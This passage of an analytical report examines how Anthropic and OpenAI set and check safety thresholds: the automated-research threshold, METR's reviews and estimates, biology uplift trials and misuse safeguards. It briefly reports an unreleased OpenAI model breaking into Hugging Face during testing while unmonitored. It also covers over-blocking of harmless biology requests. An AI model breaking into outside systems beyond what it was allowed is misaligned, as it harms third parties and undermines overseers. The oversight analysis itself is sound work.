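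The old commitment also rested on an internal estimate, so the change did not lower the grade of the evidence. Anthropic judged whether a model had reached the next level and which risks were acceptable. The change removed the fixed consequence of an unfavourable estimate. This could make Anthropic's reports more candid, because a developer that must stop after crossing a threshold has a reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed one, just as a bank that must raise capital after every write-down has a reason to avoid write-downs. But candid reports are less useful if the developer doesn't have to act on them.

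In place of the old promise, Anthropic now has commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If it has developed, or is about to develop, a model over the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
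- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay as needed to match or exceed their protections.
- If a single competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

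If one rival is a few months behind Anthropic and has weak safeguards, neither of the commitments to delay applies, because Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead and not every competitor is careful. This is the race that worries people most, and Anthropic designed the new policy so that it could continue in it. Anthropic also needs information about competitors' unreleased models to decide which scenario applies, and it admits that it often won't have enough.

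Version 3.1 clarifies that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate (Anthropic, April 2026). On 30 November 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei presents Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary, and he still considers a pause in development both infeasible and undesirable. A voluntary pause can protect people as well as an obligatory one while it lasts, but Anthropic can end it without breaking a promise.

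OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* attributed this provision to growing competitive pressure. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, but it would make that comparison itself.

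### OpenAI's halt rule and Astra

OpenAI has kept a firmer written rule than Anthropic. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026 it had to apply this rule to a forthcoming model called Astra.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before from internal evaluations and expert assessments. Constantin reported that OpenAI paused work on Astra and about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models meant for deployment. On 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the company's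 first model to do so, and described the stronger safeguards under which OpenAI would release it.

OpenAI raised its estimate of the danger on its own evidence, against its commercial interest, and stopped work as a result. This is evidence against the view that a developer's internal estimates always come out in its favour. But the rule requires little. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has written its own definition of a Critical standard. Twenty-five days after first raising the possibility, OpenAI had a set of safeguards it was satisfied with, and no outsider had to agree that they were enough.

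Around the same time, a real incident showed that another of OpenAI's estimates had been too low. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made the monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on all models above a certain capability, which uses about 20% more computing power. OpenAI still has to judge which models are capable enough to fall under the rule, but it no longer has to guess how each one will behave before deciding whether to monitor it.

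### Where the firm wording is

The table below sorts the main commitments. "Must" covers anything the developer says it will do or requires of itself, though both frameworks are voluntary and each company can rewrite its own.

| Commitment | Force | Evidence | Checkable quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Judge whether a model has crossed a threshold | Must | Internal estimate | For automated research only |
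| Keep weapons safeguards at least as robust as before | Must | Internal estimate | None |
| Include bug bounties among those safeguards | Must, though specifics may change | Outside adversarial test | None |
| Publish risk reports | Must | Internal estimate | Every 3 to 6 months |
| Get a review of a heavily redacted report on a model over the research threshold | Must | Outside review | Comments requested within 30 days |
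| Get a review when the Trust asks for one | Must | Outside review | Comments requested within 30 days |
| Commission a check of its procedures | Must | Outside review | About once a year |
| Delay development if it has a clear lead | Must | Internal estimate | None |
| Pause in other circumstances | May | Internal estimate | None |
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| Judge whether a model is High or Critical | Must | Internal estimate | For self-improvement only |
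| Withhold a High model until safeguards are sufficient | Must | Internal estimate | None |
| Halt development of a Critical model until it has specified a standard | Must | Internal estimate | None |
| Take outside feedback on which capabilities to track | Where appropriate | Outside review | None |
| Have outsiders stress-test safeguards | If OpenAI judges it warranted and good testing is available | Outside adversarial test | None |
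| Relax requirements because of a competitor | May | Internal estimate | None |

Nine of the fifteen commitments rest on an internal estimate, including all those on whether a model is too dangerous to develop or release. Two involve adversarial tests by outsiders. Anthropic's bug bounties are the firmer of these, and their participants gain from finding a failure, unlike assessors on a fixed fee. But neither company says what result would count as failing. If bounty hunters found ten serious jailbreaks in a month, Anthropic would presumably fix them, but its framework wouldn't require it to change its risk estimate or withdraw the model.

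The rules that combine firm wording with checkable quantities are mostly about paperwork. Anyone can check whether Anthropic has published a risk report in the last six months, while the rules about danger rely on words like "strong" and "sufficiently". The two definitions of research speed are exceptions, but both depend on judgments that only the developer can make.

Anthropic's framework used to include more numerical requirements. Its first version required tests every three months and a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model that passed would still be well short of a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance. It reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had not designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer, and had run some tests without basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged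 that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most.

The next version extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly, and that nobody could yet predict reliably how large a buffer should be. Both explanations are plausible, and a badly chosen number can do harm. But if the earlier policy had not specified three months and a factor of six, Anthropic could not have reported that it was three days late or that it had no evidence for a sixfold buffer.

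## Anthropic's estimate of how far AI speeds up its own research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the only one in its framework with numbers, so outsiders can get closer to checking it than any of the others. In two risk reports in 2026, Anthropic assessed how close its models were to automating research, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed both assessments with access to unpublished material. METR agreed each time that the risk of a catastrophe was small. But it thought that the evidence in the first report didn't establish this, and that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold by the time of the second.

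### The survey behind the February report

A model that could do AI research by itself could design its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's other, less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it couldn't automate AI research, which the company treats as an early proxy for other fields. The entry-level standard dates from March 2025, when Anthropic split an older threshold into two, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and the other for dramatically accelerating progress.

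Automated tests could no longer show whether a model met that standard, because Anthropic's models scored so close to the top on most of them that the results couldn't distinguish a strong model from one that could replace a researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* goes through that survey question by question.

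The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4, Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box. Even 16 such answers would have placed the probability only somewhere between 0 and 50%, a range far too wide to support a claim of very low risk.

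Five of the 16 gave a different answer at first. Anthropic messaged them directly and then reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But Anthropic disclosed in correspondence with METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, but it had counted a missing answer as a "no".

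Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. If other employees had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out, so the corrections could only make the model look less capable. A bank would introduce the same bias if it sought second opinions only on low appraisals. METR also thought employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey, although the summaries it saw gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.

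The survey's wording was slanted the same way. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", referring to the level above its existing protections, and told staff at the top of the survey that their answers were a main input in ruling that level out or in. The key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR rated the wording, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor problems. It was more worried about the answer scale and about whether people can judge how much AI helps them at all, since its own trials with software developers had made it doubt their estimates.

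Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people kept choosing the research direction, research would not be fully automated. But progress could still be enormously faster, and that speed could lead to the dangers Anthropic described. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. It thought this was likely but lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to investigate it.

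METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's published evidence alone. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than a test, since a company that had automated its research might not disclose it. But neither depended on what Anthropic's staff thought of their own model, and together they supported Anthropic's conclusion more strongly than the survey had.

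The review changed how the evidence was described but not the rating. METR wrote a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer. METR also recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)". The work ran from 6 March to 27 April. Neither the risk report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

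### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the report, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk and disclosed a gap in its weapons classifiers. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it did so with less conviction because even its best task-based tests had saturated.

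Once the tests were exhausted, the assessment depended on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), and Anthropic believed AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR received a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

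METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so models can cross it while the risk is still low. The warning is useless if a company waits for the danger itself before declaring the threshold crossed.

### Why a range would have told readers more

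Given Anthropic's central estimate, its public sentence was true, but it would have been equally true if AI had made research only 1.2 times as fast. Suppose the error in the estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the central estimate is 1.4, there is about a 2% chance that the true figure is above 2. If it is 1.97, the chance is about 46%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it would have put the chance somewhat below 46%, but still far above 2%.

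A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show readers how the estimate is changing. An estimate can rise from 1.2 to 1.97 over several reports without changing the public answer, and then a further rise of 0.03 reverses it. Banks, by contrast, publish their capital ratios. If the minimum is 8% and a bank reports 8.05%, investors can see that a small loss would put it below the minimum.

A firm answer has some merit because a safety framework has to trigger actions, such as an outside review, and these require yes-or-no decisions. But Anthropic could have given the range along with the answer. Outsiders have the most reason to examine the estimate when it is near the threshold, because a small change can then determine whether the company has further duties.

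### METR's estimate of November 2026

Anthropic also let METR make its own estimate. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that the company invited METR in as it prepared to go public. Anthropic had mixed incentives, because faster research may attract investors but also brings the company closer to a threshold that is supposed to make it more careful.

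METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. As Brinsa notes, it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR chose its own methods and drew its own conclusions, but it used Anthropic's measurements, much as an auditor might build an independent estimate from a company's records. The result therefore counts as outside review but doesn't mark the claim to market.

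The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one number. METR found that Anthropic's best score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models greatly affected this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The system card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and the recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Outside forecasters had been further off, including Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who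 had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Outside models aren't automatically more accurate, and in this case the insiders had better data.

The confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its analysis, for instance by assuming a different spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look bigger than it was.

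The benchmark scores alone could support anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Drawing on other evidence as well, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can check only the weaker part of the case. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

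METR ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to make a model) as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher there said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said colleagues used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take a day or two, and that with AI they tested far more ideas.

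*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Lorica cautions that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work that research depends on, such as choosing which experiment to run next.

### Five figures that measure different things

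Several other figures about AI research at Anthropic were circulating by November, and they are easy to confuse. For example, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

| What the figure measures | Figure | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's data |
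| Speed of research, compared with having no help from AI | Just below 2 times | Anthropic, in its private August report |
| Speed of employees at their own work, with the best internal model | About 12 times | Anthropic's staff, in informal polls |
| Code shipped per engineer, compared with 2021 to 2025 | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Share of research and development work that Claude led | 26% | Anthropic, using ratings by its own models |

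*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how the 12-fold and twofold figures could both be right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She starts from the premise that a model's capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, that product grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would ordinarily take three years (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve at about 2.5 to 3 times the old rate, a range she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

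Cotra next converts her range of 2 to 3 for the speedup in algorithmic progress into an increase in researchers' labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to have them. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling that rate with the same compute therefore takes nine times as much labour, and her range becomes 4 to 9. She then raises it to about 10, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster.

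This comes close to the 12-fold figure from the staff polls, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. The polls were emoji votes on Slack, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and it changes a lot if labour gets slightly more or less weight. The calculation is more useful as a warning that a company can make its researchers ten times as productive while only doubling the pace at which its models improve.

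The amount of code is an even less direct measure. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's eightfold figure and calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumed that a line of code was as useful and concise as before 2025. This assumption matters because AI systems can easily write long code. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. An earlier claim about productivity had a similar problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes interpreting that claim strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. According to the post, a gain that large is very unlikely.

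The 26% estimate measures how much of the work Claude led under human supervision, not how much faster the research went. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and people had taken as long as before on the other 74%, research would have been about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps people with the work they lead, or smaller, since Claude's work takes time and may include projects that nobody would have done otherwise. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work its models had done. The estimate's rapid rise from February to August is harder to dismiss than its level, provided the models applied the same standard in both months.

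### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She describes the threshold as having two conditions, that progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible reason for it. METR's rate of about 2 and its view that AI was the main cause do seem to meet them. But METR measured something slightly different from what Anthropic's policy requires.

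The policy's historical baseline is the fastest progress Anthropic had sustained without much help from AI, whereas METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, including the slow stretch. Against a faster baseline, the same progress would be less than double. METR's figure also covers well-specified tasks, while the policy applies to overall progress.

Progress must also be double what Anthropic would expect today without AI, and METR's central figures fall short of that. If the old rate is 1, the new rate is 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then the rate without AI would be 1.2, and AI would have made progress 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. With the same 80% share, the new rate would have to be about 2.7 times the old one for AI to have doubled progress. METR said that even 3 times wouldn't surprise it, so the condition may have been met, but its best guess implies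 that it hasn't. A modest change in the 80% guess would also change the result.

Anthropic mostly agreed with METR. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories speed up.

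By then Anthropic was already changing its public position. In a securities filing the week METR published, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Within days it announced that it had met it, three months after saying it had not yet done so. METR's findings may have contributed, since Anthropic had to read them before publication to redact them. But the announcement rested on Anthropic's own forecast, which is also an internal estimate.

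## Biological weapons risk: test scores and trials with people

Developers rely on proxy evaluations to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and since early 2025 the best models have outscored human experts on several of them. But when researchers gave mid-2025 models to novices in a real laboratory, the models helped much less than expected from those scores.

### How a score becomes a risk estimate

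Question sets are the cheapest way to estimate biological weapons risk. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, contains virology questions that include images, and developers compare a model's score with the experts' average. Longer planning tasks require a model to work through many steps of a process in writing. In studies with people, researchers measure "uplift", which is how much better participants do with a model than without one, or they ask experts to rate the model's help.

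The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three ways in which developers argue from such tests to a conclusion about risk:

- Relative capability: the new model is no more capable than one the developer has already judged safe. This works only if the earlier judgment was right.
- Bottlenecks: the model can't help with a step that would stop most attackers. This depends on experts having picked the right step.
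- Threat simulation: people attempt a harmless version of a large part of the attack, with and without the model. This needs the fewest assumptions, but it is slow and expensive, and the simulation has to be realistic.

A high score on a question set is a long way from a higher risk of attack. Besides drawing out the model's full ability, a developer who wants to connect them has to assume that:

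- a model that answers questions about laboratory work can also help someone do it;
- an untrained person would ask it the right questions and notice its mistakes;
- the person could manage all the other steps, from obtaining materials to using the weapon.

The score overstates the danger if any of these assumptions is wrong, but it understates the danger if the testers drew out too little of the model's ability. A developer therefore can't assume that errors in its proxy evaluations will overstate the danger.

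### Explaining what the scores mean

In 2025 a critic objected that developers' evaluation reports often showed strong results but mostly didn't explain why those results implied that a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 had matched or beaten experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI described its models as only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices and didn't say what result would have changed that assessment. Google DeepMind had published scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic had given thresholds for many of its tests but rarely explained what those thresholds meant.

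In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic answers part of this criticism by stating which scores it considers notable. On two long planning tasks the bar was 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the virology questions the bar was the experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed its lower threshold, which covers help with known weapons, so it did not use the strong scores to argue that the model was safe. It also said it had lost confidence in a third test and plans to drop it, because the automatic grading could pass designs that wouldn't work and fail some that would.

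The card is less clear about the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The model also did well on automated tests for this threshold, scoring above the 75th percentile of 57 human specialists on a task in predicting and designing biological sequences. Anthropic calls such tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators, so passing them doesn't mean that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic argued that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it, based mainly on the opinions of people who had worked with the model.

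Biology experts gave the model's help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two chemistry experts rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With so few raters, adding or removing one could change the results. The reviewers found that the model presented overoptimistic plans, made errors that took expertise to catch and rarely produced new ideas.

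Anthropic also worked with Frontier Design Group on an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Independent experts graded the plans. Teams with a specialist in plant disease scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from that of the generalists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. These results fit poorly with Anthropic's conclusion that the model couldn't replace scarce specialists. Five teams on one defensive task can't settle the matter, and the specialists spotted a technical trade-off that the model had missed. But Anthropic doesn't specify in the card how much better the generalists would have had to do for it to reach the opposite conclusion.

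### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested whether models' test scores carry over to laboratory work. By then, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026) by a co-author of the trial.

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone, without protocols or technical instruction, on five tasks that together resemble the process of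 building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a harmless virus commonly used in gene therapy.

Participants in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, so classifiers that block biology requests can't explain the result. All participants received four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and the researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began. The Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders and had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

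The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so, compared with five in the internet group.

| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% range 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
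| Succeeded at cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Success at a typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 | 95% range 0.74 to 2.62 |

Each P value is the chance of seeing a benefit at least as large as the one observed if AI made no difference. Only the result for regular attenders is significant at the usual 0.05 level. That result deserves some caution because it was one of many comparisons and left out 25 people who had dropped out or missed too many sessions. The researchers also devised the pooled estimate after seeing how few people had finished.

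Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 cases. AI seems to have helped people get started and get further, without making them noticeably more likely to finish.

### How much the trial should change the estimate

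The researchers had planned for far higher success rates, about 19% with the internet alone and 40% with AI. Outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a benefit if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if it tripled them.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices, but fairly weak evidence against a moderate one. A trial of this size would find no significant benefit about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if AI made no difference. An observer who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40% (0.64 ÷ 1.59), based only on the lack of a significant result. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 22%.

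The measured uplift was larger in tests on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. That entire range lies just above the range for a typical task in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The studies measured different things, so the two ratios aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who had used the computer-based figure to estimate laboratory uplift would probably have overestimated it.

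Here, outside evidence moved a safety estimate in the developer's favour. Merrill Lynch's sale showed that its model had overvalued its securities, whereas this trial found less danger than the proxies had suggested. The trial replaced an assumption about what novices could do in a laboratory with an observation. It wasn't an adversarial test, since nobody was searching for the most harmful way to use the models.

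How participants used the models may partly explain the gap. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, and novices may not have recognised them. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. People who used AI more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, so more access alone may not help much. In Zhang's study, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which also suggests that the novices weren't making full use of them.

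### Later models, experts and other steps

The trial's result applies to novices using mid-2025 models. Newer models make different mistakes, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, especially if someone adds specialised tools to a model.

The trial also doesn't measure how much AI helps trained scientists, who can ask precise questions and reject bad answers. Anthropic's testers of Mythos 5.1 observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. The higher threshold concerns well-resourced teams, so a study of undergraduates provides almost no evidence about it. Some evidence comes from real use, though the developer is its source. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists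 who had used its models in ways that it said could support biological weapons development.

The trial also gave participants a stocked laboratory and had them do the tasks separately, some in simplified form. A real attacker would have to find equipment and materials and join the steps together, which would make success less likely. But an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks.

Even a large effect in the laboratory wouldn't raise the overall risk by the same factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, forecasters would associate it with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The risk would double if, for example, a quarter of it grew fivefold and the rest stayed the same (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2). Estimating harm from uplift still depends on judgment,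 which no laboratory trial can replace.

### Acting as if a model has crossed a threshold

A developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can protect it as though it had. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections on this basis. According to the *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company's tests couldn't rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help. Anthropic has since treated several other models the same way, including Claude Opus 5.5. The *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 22 September, treats the lower threshold as reached and the higher one as not reached.

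Accountants have a similar habit, called prudence. A shop that paid $100 for goods records them at $80 if it expects to sell them for $80, but at $100 if it expects to sell them for $130. This makes the shop less likely to overstate what it owns, but a reader who sees $100 in the accounts can't tell whether the goods are worth $100 or $130. Similarly, readers who see that a model is "treated as having reached the threshold" learn which protections apply, but not whether the model is dangerous. The developer also has less reason to find out once it has those protections. Anthropic acknowledges that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant safeguards are already in place.

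Caution also hinders legitimate users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests it blocked on that model by about 85% because too many were harmless. It continued to block work with both peaceful and harmful uses in fields such as virology and toxicology. Overcautious safety estimates can stop people from doing research, which overcautious financial accounts rarely do, so a developer can't choose the most cautious estimate every time.

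Anthropic has taken some of the precautions for the higher threshold without treating it as reached. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 was still below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On Mythos 5, it restricted access to more kinds of biology research, and it kept those restrictions for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. This seems a sensible response to an unclear result, and it makes it less important whether a model is classed as above or below the threshold.

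But the later judgments rely on the earlier ones. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was modestly more capable than Mythos 5 and shared its main weaknesses, and that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. Even if both comparisons are right, the later models may be over the threshold too if the unclear judgment about Mythos 5 was wrong. A series of modest improvements can also add up to a large one.

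### Mythos 5.2 and sudden changes

Anthropic released its next model on 9 November 2026 in two versions. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of another 16-hour exercise with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they couldn't have finished in time without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

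Mowshowitz agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but wanted to know what higher number would have meant that it had. This is much the same complaint as in 2025. He also expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses these models share, and doubts Anthropic's method would catch this in advance.

His doubt is reasonable, because the case that the model is below the threshold depends on those weaknesses. Anthropic already reports that better prompts and tools reduce some of them, although the lack of new ideas persists. After the model's release, a group working for months might find a technique that small teams missed in 16 hours. Trials like that of Hong and colleagues give stronger evidence, but theirs took eight weeks in the laboratory and another six months to publish, while Mythos 5.2 came out seven weeks after Opus 5.5.

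## Misuse safeguards: developers' block rates and outside attackers' results

Once a developer treats a model as dangerous, it has to show that its safeguards keep the dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. Developers usually support this with a block rate, the share of harmful requests that the safeguards stop. Outside testers more often report how long they took to get past the safeguards. Neither measure would have revealed that Anthropic's biology classifiers failed to run on part of the company's traffic for eleven months.

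### How safeguards came to carry the argument

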